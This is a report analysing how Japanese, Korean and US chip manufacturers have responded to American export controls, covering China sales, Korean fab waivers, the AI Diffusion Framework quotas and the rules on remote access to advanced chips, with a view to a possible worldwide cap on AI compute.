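Tokyo Electron's sales in China fell from ¥279.4 billion to ¥175.5 billion, according to figures attributed to the newspaper Nikkei Asia. The figures are consistent with the last quarters of 2024 and 2025. In the earlier quarter, China made up 42.7% of the company's sales, and total sales were ¥654.5 billion according to Quartr's *Tokyo Electron (8035) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2026). Multiplying the two gives almost exactly ¥279.4 billion. The table adds the quarters that followed, with sales in China calculated from the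 country's share of total sales.

| Quarter | Total sales | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | ¥654.5 billion | ¥279.4 billion | ¥375 billion |
| January–March 2025 | ¥655.4 billion | ¥225 billion | ¥431 billion |
| October–December 2025 | ¥552.0 billion | ¥175.5 billion | ¥377 billion |
| January–March 2026 | ¥711.8 billion | ¥192 billion | ¥520 billion |

Sales outside China hardly grew between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, so any growth in South Korea and Taiwan did little more than offset lower sales elsewhere. AI orders had not yet replaced the lost sales in China. In the first quarter of 2026, however, sales outside China were 21% higher than a year earlier, which more than made up for the decline in China.

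Tokyo Electron, Advantest, Screen, Disco and Kokusai Electric together sold ¥1.47 trillion of equipment in China in the year to March 2026, 12% less than the year before. This was their first combined decline, according to TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026). Sales fell by nearly 20% at the three companies that make machines for forming circuits on wafers, but rose by about 20% at Advantest and nearly 10% at Disco.

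Export controls are only part of the explanation. China's equipment market stayed about the same size in 2025, at $49.3 billion, but Chinese toolmakers took more of it. Their share of spending on wafer-processing equipment rose from 10% in 2021 to 21% in 2025, UDN reports. In etching, one of Tokyo Electron's main businesses, their share rose from 10% to 37%, according to the research firm MIR. Tokyo Electron attributed a sharp drop in early 2025 to shipments it had brought forward and to lower investment by newer Chinese chipmakers.

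The two causes overlap, though. China now requires chipmakers to buy more than half the equipment for new production lines from domestic suppliers, and the fear of losing foreign machines makes such a policy more attractive. Japan's experience with South Korea suggests the same. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of photoresist and two other chip materials to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. The South Korean government responded by helping local companies develop substitutes, and some Japanese suppliers built plants in South Korea to get around Japan's rules. In March 2023 Japan announced that it would lift those restrictions and impose the new ones on chip equipment.

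The AI boom has since made the losses in China easier to bear. Japanese equipment sales averaged a record ¥526 billion a month in the three months to May 2026, according to TechNews' *日本晶片設備銷售超旺 續破「5 千億」、刷新史高* (2026). dpa-AFX's *Tokyo Electron H1 Profit Jumps; Announces FY Outlook* (2026) reports that Tokyo Electron's sales rose 41.3% in the six months to September and that the company expects sales of ¥3.7 trillion for the year to March 2027.

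That forecast puts Tokyo Electron's sales about ¥1.26 trillion above the previous year's. China accounted for 34.1% of the previous year's sales, or roughly ¥830 billion, according to the analyst site Envalith. The expected increase is about 1.5 times the company's sales to China, so a worldwide compute cap that held its total sales at the previous year's level would take away more expected revenue than a complete ban on selling to China.

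### What China is retaliating against

China has threatened Japan over chip policy before. In July 2023, shortly before Japan's equipment controls took effect, Beijing announced export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. The announcement did not single out Japan and was probably also a response to Dutch and American controls. Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki (2024), in *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls*, reported a more direct warning of severe economic retaliation if Tokyo further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota feared that this retaliation would hurt its own business, even though the restrictions were aimed at the chip industry.

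The stated reason for China's 2026 measures against Japan and their timing suggest that they mostly respond to Japan's defence policy and its position on Taiwan, rather than to its controls on chip equipment. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. In January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to military users in Japan. In June it put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watchlist, citing national security (Hsiao, 2026, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*).

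China has also tightened its control over rare earths, which Japanese companies need for motors and electronics. It exported 123 tonnes of rare-earth magnets to Japan in May 2026, 34.6% less than in April, while its total magnet exports fell 7.7%. As of June, it had sent Japan no terbium oxide or dysprosium oxide since November, the month of Takaichi's remarks.

The case of dichlorosilane, a gas chipmakers use to deposit thin films on wafers, is less clear. Japan leads in the purest grades. Since 8 September 2026, Chinese importers of the Japanese product have had to pay customs a deposit of up to 99.2% of its value, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026). The deposits apply while officials finish an anti-dumping investigation, and Shin-Etsu is among the exporters affected. Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara protested and said Japan would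 "respond appropriately".

China says the measure protects its own producers from cheap imports. But it opened the investigation in January, a day after banning dual-use exports to Japan's military, so the Taiwan dispute is a likely motive. It could also have chosen a chip material because it wants domestic suppliers anyway. Nothing about the measure ties it specifically to Japan's 2023 controls.

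The deposits may do limited damage. Chinese chipmakers can find other suppliers of ordinary grades of the gas, since the world market is very competitive. Chipmakers that need ultrapure gas may keep buying from Japan, because even at twice the price it would add little to the cost of a chip.

The dispute makes further export controls harder for Japan because China could still cut off more rare earths, which gives carmakers reason to oppose new restrictions on chip equipment. It also makes new controls easier, because China has already carried out much of its retaliation over Japan's position on Taiwan, so the threat of more deters Japan less.

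### Rapidus, Kumamoto and the state's stake

Japan's government wants the country to make advanced chips again. Japan's share of world chip production fell from 50% in 1990 to about 10%, and in 2021 METI warned that it could reach zero by 2030. The government has aimed to triple domestic chip revenue to more than ¥13 trillion by 2030.

Its first large project was TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, on the southern island of Kyushu. The state offered up to ¥476 billion, half the expected capital cost, and TSMC promised to produce there for at least ten years. The plant makes older types of chip for cars and image sensors, so a cap on AI compute would hardly affect it. A cap could affect Kumamoto's second plant more. In February 2026 TSMC's C. C. Wei told Takaichi that the company would make three-nanometre chips there, and AI accelerators are among the main uses for those chips.

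Rapidus, founded in 2022 with money from Toyota, Sony and other large companies, is much riskier. It plans to start mass production of two-nanometre chips in Hokkaido in 2027 with technology from IBM, although it has never made chips commercially. The government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion to it by 2025 and has since promised more, including money to buy its shares. A state-backed fund also bought JSR, a leading photoresist maker, in 2024.

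These investments give Japan's government a direct financial interest in how a treaty shares out the right to make chips. A cap on compute use would reduce demand for advanced chips just when Rapidus needed customers. A quota based on past production would be even worse for Rapidus, which has none, because it would favor established producers such as TSMC. Japan could accept a quota in principle but demand a large exception for new entrants.

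Workers are less likely to push the government into a fight. The number of people aged 25 to 40 making electronic components and circuits in Japan fell from 380,000 to 240,000 in ten years, according to Teece and Linden, and the industry has been asking for tens of thousands more workers. Many laid-off chip plant workers could probably find another job there, unless a global cap hit every employer at once.

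### Tokyo and The Hague on the MATCH Act

The Dutch trade minister lobbied Congress against the Act, and his government called the Act's measures unacceptable. Most coverage of the lobbying has been about the Dutch, but this is weak evidence that Japan has objected less, because a government can object just as firmly in private. If Japan has been quieter, there are several plausible reasons.

Japan needs American protection more than the Netherlands does. It hosts more than 50,000 American troops, and its dispute with China is about a war that might begin near its islands. Takaichi wants Washington to support her on Taiwan, so public criticism of a security law aimed at China would be awkward for her. Despite the alliance, Japanese companies are not enthusiastic about American rules. In a survey of 100 companies critical to Japan's economic security, taken before the 2023 controls, 59.5%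 reported higher costs from American trade barriers and 33.8% from Chinese ones. None planned to reduce the share of its sales that came from China. One executive, recalling the trade disputes that led to the 1986 chip agreement, said that America "always comes knocking politically" when a foreign company grows large enough.

Japan's economy is also more diversified than the Netherlands'. At May's pace, all Japanese toolmakers would sell about ¥6.3 trillion of equipment a year, equivalent to roughly 1% of GDP, while ASML's sales alone equal nearly 3% of Dutch GDP. A Japanese prime minister can therefore give toolmakers less attention than her Dutch counterpart gives ASML. But diversification does not remove opposition to controls on China, as Toyota's fears of Chinese retaliation showed in 2024. It does more to weaken the case against a worldwide compute cap, because a cap would give China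 no particular reason to punish Japanese carmakers.

Private negotiation has served Japan well. Japan agreed to the 2023 controls privately, wrote them in its own terms, and won an exemption from the wider American rules of December 2024. But private talks with an American administration are less useful when Congress is writing the law, and the Dutch, who had won the same exemption in much the same way, still went public in 2026.

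Japan can also benefit from Dutch lobbying without joining it. The Act treats the two countries alike, so any softening of the ban on servicing that helps ASML should also help Tokyo Electron. In etching, Tokyo Electron shares an interest with Lam, which may help explain the sponsors' concession in April. This is Olson's free-rider problem among governments. Together with Japan's smaller economic stake, it seems the most convincing explanation for why Japan has been quieter.

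In talks on a worldwide cap, Japan could not leave the bargaining to the Dutch, because it would have Rapidus and its materials makers to defend. The effect of its reliance on American protection would depend on Washington's position. If the United States sponsored the treaty, Japan would find it hard to refuse, however much Tokyo Electron stood to lose.

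## Samsung's and SK hynix's factories in China: how an exemption was won and narrowed

American equipment controls threaten ASML and Tokyo Electron because both companies sell tools to Chinese chipmakers. The controls also threaten Samsung and SK hynix, which own large factories in China and need American tools to run them. Since 2022 Washington has let those factories keep operating, but it has changed the terms three times.

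### What the two companies make in China

In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted the supply of American equipment and expertise to plants in China that make advanced chips. According to the CSIS think-tank study *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, the rules counted DRAM as advanced at 18 nanometres or below and NAND at 128 layers or more. NAND makers stack storage cells in layers, and more layers mean more storage per chip at a lower cost. The rules applied based on what a plant made and where it was, so they covered Korean-owned plants too.

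| Plant | Owner | Product | Share of the owner's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | Samsung | NAND | About 40% of its NAND |
| Wuxi | SK hynix | DRAM | About 40% of its DRAM |
| Dalian | SK hynix | NAND | About a fifth of its NAND capacity |
| Suzhou | Samsung | Packaging and testing | – |
| Chongqing | SK hynix | Packaging and testing | – |

The Xi'an share comes from The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*, and the other figures come from Blocks and Files' *US clamps down on Samsung, SK hynix fabs in China* (2025). Dalian matters more than its share suggests because it makes all the NAND for Solidigm, the American subsidiary that SK hynix built from Intel's old memory business.

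A memory plant that cannot bring in tools declines slowly. Its existing machines keep working for a while, but parts wear out, and competitors that move to chips with more layers can undercut it. Blocks and Files estimates that replacing Solidigm's production in China with production elsewhere would cost $10 billion to $20 billion over several years.

### The waiver of 2022 and the open-ended status of 2023

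Within days of announcing the controls, Commerce gave both companies a one-year waiver. That kept the plants supplied, but a year is a short time for planning investment in a chip factory. In February 2023 Alan Estevez, who then ran export controls at Commerce, said Washington would probably cap how advanced a chip the companies could make in China.

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department expanded Samsung's and SK hynix's "validated end-user" (VEU) status, under a programme that dates from 2007. An American committee approves a particular plant and lists the goods it may receive. Suppliers can then ship those goods without applying for a licence each time, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025). The status had no end date. South Korea's presidential office announced the decision, and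 its senior economic secretary, Choi Sang-mok, said the exemption resolved the chip industry's biggest trade problem.

The Korean government clearly made the exemption its own negotiating goal, but it is harder to establish what it gave in return. Samsung was already building a $17 billion plant in Texas, and the SK group had promised large American investments in July 2022. Both commitments came before the first waiver, so they may have created goodwill but were not agreed in exchange for it. In April 2023 the White House reportedly asked Seoul to discourage its chipmakers from filling the gap if China banned products from Micron, their American rival, but Seoul made no public promise to do so.

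The US had its own reasons to grant the exemption. It let American toolmakers keep selling to the Korean-owned plants in China and preserved a large source of memory chips for buyers worldwide. The US also needed South Korea's help with the wider controls. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in December 2024 that she had to make sure China could not simply buy restricted goods from Japan, Korea or Europe.

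### The HBM control of December 2024

VEU status protected the companies' factories in China but not their sales to Chinese customers. On 2 December 2024, Commerce restricted exports of HBM to China. Exporters had until the end of the month to comply, which helps explain why Samsung shipped an estimated $1.4 billion of HBM to China that December.

Samsung almost certainly lost more than SK hynix, which was selling most of its HBM to Nvidia. Samsung was still trying to get Nvidia's approval for its newest HBM, and Chinese companies were important buyers of its older types. Samsung's HBM sales fell in the first quarter of 2025, and the company partly blamed export controls on AI chips.

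The worldwide shortage did not help Samsung at once, because Nvidia was slow to accept its HBM. Once Samsung had caught up technically, demand outside China far exceeded the sales it had lost. Bernstein estimates Samsung's HBM sales for the third quarter of 2026 at $8.7 billion, about six times the December 2024 shipments, although those included a month of stockpiling. SK hynix had few lost sales to replace, because Nvidia wanted all the HBM it could get.

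### Washington withdraws the status

On 29 August 2025 Commerce announced that it would end VEU status for the three Korean-owned chip plants from 31 December. It said it would license equipment to keep the plants running but did not intend to license equipment to expand their capacity or upgrade their technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) called the status a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage, because no American-owned chip plant in China had it.

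That argument is weaker than it sounds because Micron's main plant in China packages and tests memory made elsewhere, so equal rules hurt it much less than they hurt Samsung or SK hynix. Chris Miller, author of the book *Chip War*, thought Micron might gain from the decision. Chinese toolmakers might also gain, since their machines could fill gaps in the Korean companies' plants.

Trade bargaining is another possible explanation. In June 2025, when Commerce first raised the idea, a White House official said Washington was "just laying the groundwork" in case its trade truce with China collapsed. The announcement came the same week President Lee Jae Myung left a summit with President Trump without a written version of their tariff deal, according to Business Standard's *US makes it harder for SK Hynix, Samsung to make chips*. The exemption may have been useful for pressuring both Beijing and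 Seoul, though neither link is certain.

South Korea's industry ministry said it had told the US Commerce Department that stable operation of the plants in China was important to the world's chip supply. The government promised more talks and made no public threat. American toolmakers had reason to share its concern, as Lam Research's shares fell 4.4% after the announcement, Applied Materials' 2.9% and KLA's 2.8%. China's commerce ministry also objected, which may not have helped South Korea's case in Washington.

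The companies had no formal chance to comment before the rule became final, because American export-control law does not require one. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year and estimated that the paperwork would take 495 hours, or half an hour for each form. The larger burden was the risk that a plant would stand idle while officials considered a request for a spare part.

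### Annual approvals

Just before the deadline, Washington partly relented. Each company can now submit a list of the equipment and parts its Chinese plants will need in the coming year, which American officials approve or refuse. Segye Ilbo's *美, 삼성·SK 中반도체공장 장비반입 규제완화…연간계획 승인* reports that both companies received approval for 2026. The bar on expansion and upgrades remained. Some in the industry doubted that anyone could accurately predict a year's needs.

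Seoul had kept negotiating, and in November 2025 the two governments had put their tariff deal in writing, including $350 billion of Korean investment in the United States. The investment may not explain the licences, because Washington had also agreed a new truce with Beijing at the end of October and had said from the start that it would let existing plants operate. The annual system may have been mainly a practical way to avoid 1,000 separate decisions.

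It also gave the US more control than VEU status had, because American officials could now see what each plant planned to install, limit the quantity and reconsider every year. The 2026 licence for Dalian limited the amount of equipment, according to The Standard's *SK Hynix conditions new US factory on more US chip equipment exports*.

The bar on upgrades may be less strict than Commerce's statement suggested. Samsung is converting Xi'an from NAND with about 200 layers to a 286-layer type. It aims to produce 5,000 wafers a month in December 2026 and 40,000 a month a year later. SK hynix wants to move Dalian from 192 layers to at least 240. Both companies say they are working closely with Washington, and Samsung adds that it is not increasing capacity. Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, could not establish how much of the necessary equipment American officials had licensed.

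### Dalian and the New York factory

In 2026 SK hynix's subsidiary Solidigm made a planned American factory conditional on a licence to produce more in China. SK hynix had built an extra production hall at Dalian, called Mod B, in 2023 but left it partly empty when memory prices slumped. By October 2026 NAND prices had risen sevenfold since mid-2023, and Solidigm wanted to fill the hall.

The offer was $45 billion for two plants in Marcy, New York, and perhaps $100 billion over time. Solidigm's co-chief executive, Richard Chin, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler in late August, and one person familiar with the talks said the officials seemed eager to find a solution. Company executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times in about two months and worked with them to revise the applications. TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's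 plans* (2026) reports that they also had to ask the Treasury to waive its limits on investment in China.

The two sides disagreed about what counts as expansion. SK hynix argued that it was only putting tools into an existing hall. It told Reuters that it was not seeking to increase capacity (Kwon, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 美 공장 건설 조건으로 中 장비 반입 허가 요구*). But the company also said that higher output from Dalian would help pay for New York, and equipping an empty hall would add output. Kessler reasonably refused to treat this as maintenance, given the ordinary meaning of the word. He held to his position in late October, although Commerce had not formally rejected the application, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026).

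On 4 December, with the licences still not granted, New York officials said that Solidigm had dropped the project. Governor Kathy Hochul's spokesperson blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path" for the investment. The Straits Times' *SK Hynix drops plans for US$45 billion chip factory in New York* also describes a weaker market, with NAND prices falling across all product lines in November and TrendForce expecting supply to exceed demand in 2027. SK hynix had already suspended a share listing of Solidigm that might have helped finance the plants. Even with the licences, SK hynix may have had less reason to build in New York by December.

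This is the best-documented lobbying in the dispute, and it failed. A separate licence for the equipment Dalian needs in 2027 was still under negotiation in November. SK hynix therefore had to press for expansion while depending on the same officials for permission to maintain its existing operations.

Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that Washington is burdening the very companies whose investment it wants. China's state-run Global Times used the Dalian dispute to urge Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. Samsung and SK hynix could depend less on the United States by buying Chinese tools. Both were testing them by August 2026 in case Washington tightened its rules on exports and maintenance, and the tools cost 20–30% less than Western ones, according to the Thai news outlet bangkokbiznews (2026). If the companies switched, American toolmakers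 would lose sales and Chinese ones would gain experience.

### Relief for existing plants, and what it implies for AI

South Korea has been much better at protecting its companies' existing production in China than at winning permission to expand it. Each time the plants risked losing supplies, Washington found a way to keep them open. It had an interest in doing so, since a stoppage would have hurt memory buyers and American toolmakers. But even a $45 billion factory was not enough to win SK hynix permission to add production. Producers negotiating over a compute cap might likewise find it easier to protect existing plants than planned ones.

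The relief has also been unreliable. The open-ended status lasted a little over two years, while a chip factory operates for decades. Any promise that Washington can withdraw by changing a list gives a company little security. A treaty could offer producers firmer guarantees, provided its signatories did not leave the exemptions to one country's officials.

The case has a serious weakness as evidence about AI limits, though, because the factories in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian make ordinary memory, much of it for phones and computers. Letting Korean companies keep making it did little to undermine the American aim of denying China advanced AI chips. Exempting AI memory from a compute cap would directly undermine the cap. Governments that had agreed to use less compute would also be less likely to accept Seoul's main argument, that the world needs a steady supply.

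The US has treated AI hardware more harshly in some cases. The HBM control had no equivalent of VEU status for Korean sellers. In November 2026 Commerce also began to require licences when foundries such as Samsung and TSMC make advanced chips for Chinese companies, and both reportedly halted some shipments. But restrictions have not always been tighter on products closer to AI. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* describes licences issued between December 2025 and May 2026 for accelerators such as Nvidia's H200, though nobody outside the process knows how many chips were shipped. During roughly the same period, Commerce was limiting the tools SK hynix could take to an ordinary memory plant. Possible reasons are that tools create production capacity that lasts for years and that Nvidia, as an American company, had more influence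 in Washington.

Ordinary memory and AI memory are also hard to separate. Dalian's NAND goes into phones and into storage drives for AI data centres, and Samsung says it is upgrading Xi'an to meet demand from global customers, including American ones. A cap on compute use would therefore affect these plants too.

Washington allows these plants to keep operating but not to grow, which resembles a small production cap. SK hynix spent months trying to escape the limit, although in theory a producer might welcome one during a shortage because scarcity raises prices. The limit applied to its Chinese plant while its competitors could expand, and China's YMTC became the world's third-largest NAND maker in the second quarter of 2026, with 38.5% of the Chinese market. SK hynix might see a cap differently if it also restricted YMTC.

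## The 2025 American quotas on AI chips per country

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could import. This is the closest any government has come to capping compute by regulation. But the framework did not limit the global total, and it exempted Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan from the import limits.

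### How the quotas worked

The framework sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan, could buy AI chips without limit. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. The rest, including Switzerland, Poland and India, formed a middle tier with quotas, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains.

Each middle-tier country could import chips with 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) between 2025 and 2027. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, then the standard AI accelerator, does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a rating of about 15,830. The quota therefore came to

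790,000,000 / 15,830 ≈ 49,900 chips

CSIS put the price of that many H100s at about $1.25 billion. A country that used its whole quota in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more, unless it or its companies took one of the other routes described in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Route | Limit, in H100 equivalents | Uses up the country's quota |
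|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | About 50,000 per country | Yes |
| Agreement with Washington on export controls and security | Raises the quota to about 100,000 | Yes |
| Small order | About 1,700 | No |
| Approved company from outside the close allies | 320,000 by the end of 2027 | No |
| Approved company from the US or a close ally | 7% of the company's own computing power per country | No |

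The last route mattered most to the big American cloud companies. They had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and at least three quarters in the top tier, according to *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025). A company with the equivalent of 2 million H100s could have put 140,000 of them in Malaysia, nearly three times Malaysia's own quota, and 500,000 across the whole middle tier.

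Because the quota measured processing power, it allowed fewer chips as chips improved. CSIS calculated that 50,000 H100s were equivalent to only about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. A cap measured this way could reduce TSMC's business more than that of the Korean memory makers. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and a GB300 has 288, so a full quota would have needed about 4 million gigabytes with H100s and 3.8 million with GB300s. TSMC would have made only about half as many large pieces of silicon for the GB300s, even though each GB300 contains two and each H100 contains one.

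The framework was meant to keep middle-tier countries from training the most advanced models, which it defined as those needing more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The quota alone would not have prevented this. A company that gathered a country's quota of 50,000 H100s in one data centre and ran them at 40% of peak speed could have completed such a training run in about two months.

Most middle-tier countries had no plans for anywhere near 50,000 chips. The quota would have hurt a few that did, above all Malaysia. CSIS expected Malaysia's data-centre capacity to reach about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, with nearly half of it designed for advanced Nvidia chips. That share could power roughly a million H100s, about 20 times the quota, although chips belonging to approved companies would not have counted toward the limit.

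### Who objected

On the day of the announcement, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the framework "sweeping overreach" and praised the first Trump administration, an obvious appeal to the second. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned in its *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025) that the United States would lose important markets to competitors. The association and the toolmakers' association SEMI had already complained to President Biden, according to Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Blasts Biden AI Move, Lauds Trump Actions* (2025). Oracle, which had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, published several blog posts against the rule.

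The fear of losing markets had little basis in the short term, because Chinese companies had few chips to export. The think tank IFP estimated that in 2025 China would make only 1–4% as many H200-class chips as the United States, counting those that TSMC makes for American designers. The fear was more reasonable over a decade, since a country that could not rely on American chips would have good reason to help a Chinese supplier grow.

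European objections to the quotas came from buyers of AI chips. The framework put 17 EU countries under the quota and exempted the other ten. Members of the European Parliament said this would divide the single market, according to the Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). In *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, the two European commissioners said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". PISM's *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* warned that the quota could hold back plans for digital technology in Poland, one of the 17.

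American AI companies were divided. In April 2025 Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) strongly supported the rule and asked the Trump administration to strengthen it. Anthropic buys computing power, so it had no chip sales to lose, and it competes with Chinese developers.

There is little sign of public opposition from the four producing economies. The Taipei Times quoted Nvidia, an American industry group and EU officials, but nobody from Taiwan's government or TSMC. Three days after the announcement, TSMC's C. C. Wei told investors that the effect of Washington's new chip restrictions looked manageable. Foreign manufacturers may still have objected privately or through others. The Semiconductor Industry Association says it represents nearly two thirds of chip firms outside the United States. The government received 67 public comments on the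 rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

### Did the chip shortage keep manufacturers quiet?

The simplest explanation is that manufacturers had already sold everything they could make. Suppose customers want 130 chips and factories can make 100. If a quota removes 15 orders, customers want 115, so the factories still sell all 100. If the factories then expand to 120, five chips go unsold.

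The early 2025 market fitted the first case. TSMC's packaging lines could not keep up with orders, and more than three quarters of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the top tier. Events a year later also support the explanation. By early March 2026 Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China but was still waiting for Beijing to allow their import. IFP reports that Nvidia stopped making more and used the capacity for its next generation of chips, which American customers wanted. TSMC seems to have lost little or no work.

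But Nvidia was also short of chips in January 2025, and it objected loudly because it had more to lose than immediate sales. Nvidia wants developers everywhere to write software for its chips, because those who do are less likely to switch to another designer's. It also wants customers besides the American cloud companies, several of which design their own accelerators. TSMC and the memory makers care less about this, because they can also supply chips for the accelerators that Google and Amazon design.

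The quotas would have lasted until the end of 2027. TSMC was expanding its packaging capacity quickly, and the shortage might have been over by then, so a manufacturer planning new factories had reason to worry about the quotas. But political timing probably mattered more than the shortage, because companies did not have to comply for 120 days and a new president was about to take office. Manufacturers could wait to see whether he kept the rule while Nvidia and the American associations paid for the campaign against it.

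South Korea had another reason for silence, since its parliament had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol a month earlier. Foundries and packaging companies had a more direct concern that week, a separate American rule that required them to check whose chips they were making, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes.

### The withdrawal of May 2025

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the framework and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Companies would otherwise have had to start complying two days later.

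The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The first two reasons closely match what Nvidia and the chip association had said. The association had again asked for a rethink on 15 April, calling the controls too complicated, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

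American industry therefore got what it wanted, but may not have been the main cause. President Trump was visiting Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates that week to announce large AI investments, and both countries would have been under the quota. His administration was also reversing many of Biden's policies. Nvidia probably had some influence, since it had supplied the arguments the government used.

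The quotas never restricted a single order, so they cannot show how chipmakers would behave under a cap that was actually costing them money.

### The H20 and H200

In April 2025, as the quotas were nearing their end, the US government began to require a licence to export Nvidia's H20, a chip the quotas had not counted. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, with too little processing power to fall under earlier controls. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and for supplies it had promised to buy. Its purchase commitments therefore gave suppliers some protection.

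Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump in person, and in July the government said it would grant licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Nvidia reportedly ordered another 300,000 H20s from TSMC, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. Within weeks Nvidia had reportedly told suppliers, including Samsung, to stop work on the H20.

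In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25%. The rules that followed in January opened the Chinese market under a quota, which limited the processing power Nvidia could send there to half of what it shipped to American customers in the same product.

The H200 has about the same TPP rating as the H100. If the nearly 879,000 chips Washington had approved for China by May 2026 were all H200s, they equalled more than 17 of the national quotas Biden had planned for countries such as Poland. The approved chips may not all be ordered, so the 250,000 H200s Nvidia had made by March are better evidence of work for TSMC and the memory makers. Beijing's hesitation had stopped production by then, but Huang said later that month that it would restart.

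### Rented computing and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also use advanced American chips by renting them in data centres abroad. American officials had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought large numbers of chips, partly to serve customers in China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Manufacturers could therefore still supply some of the Chinese demand that the controls were supposed to block.

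On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department put on display a rule that closed much of this route, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give a company from China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. This limit, reported in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), is low, equal to about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s. Data centres that already rent out more than this to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

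The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington considers likely to let chips leak to China. American companies are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. The rule formally repeals the 2025 framework, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says "has never been enforced".

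For suppliers, the orders most at risk come from South-East Asian data centres with Chinese tenants. In early 2025 CSIS expected TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to be leasing 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027. At around 2 kilowatts per accelerator, including cooling, that would power about 300,000 current chips. The number of chips at risk is probably smaller, because some of that space would hold other equipment, officials may grant licences, and the rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, which ByteDance needs to choose videos.

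Manufacturers can probably sell the same chips to American companies as long as demand exceeds supply. This fits the Taiwanese statistics office's view that wider export controls would have little effect at first.

The rule affects foundries and packaging companies more directly by tightening the checks introduced in January 2025. They now need a licence to ship certain advanced chips if Washington has not approved or authorised the designer. Designers based in Taiwan can qualify as authorised, but those in Israel cannot, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). TSMC and Samsung could therefore lose a customer even when the finished chips would never go to China.

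### American designers and foreign manufacturers

Nvidia has had much more visible influence on these decisions than TSMC, Samsung or SK hynix. Huang could speak to the president directly, Nvidia could give the US government a share of its sales, and the administration agreed with its argument that the world should use American technology. The foreign manufacturers gained from the H20 and H200 decisions without having to ask for them publicly.

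Nvidia's influence has limits. It got permission to sell the H20 and H200 but could not make Beijing accept them. The November rule took effect without prior public comment. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work, and WilmerHale sees this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Huang had resigned only days earlier. The resignation may have weakened Nvidia's influence, though the rule had long been in preparation.

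Chip manufacturers cannot count on Nvidia to defend their interests in every dispute. A cap on the use of compute would hurt both, but a production quota could divide them, because manufacturers would charge higher prices and Nvidia would have to pay them. Nvidia would then have reason to lobby against a quota that its suppliers might accept.

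## 14 September 2026: chip shares after AI leaders called for a slower pace

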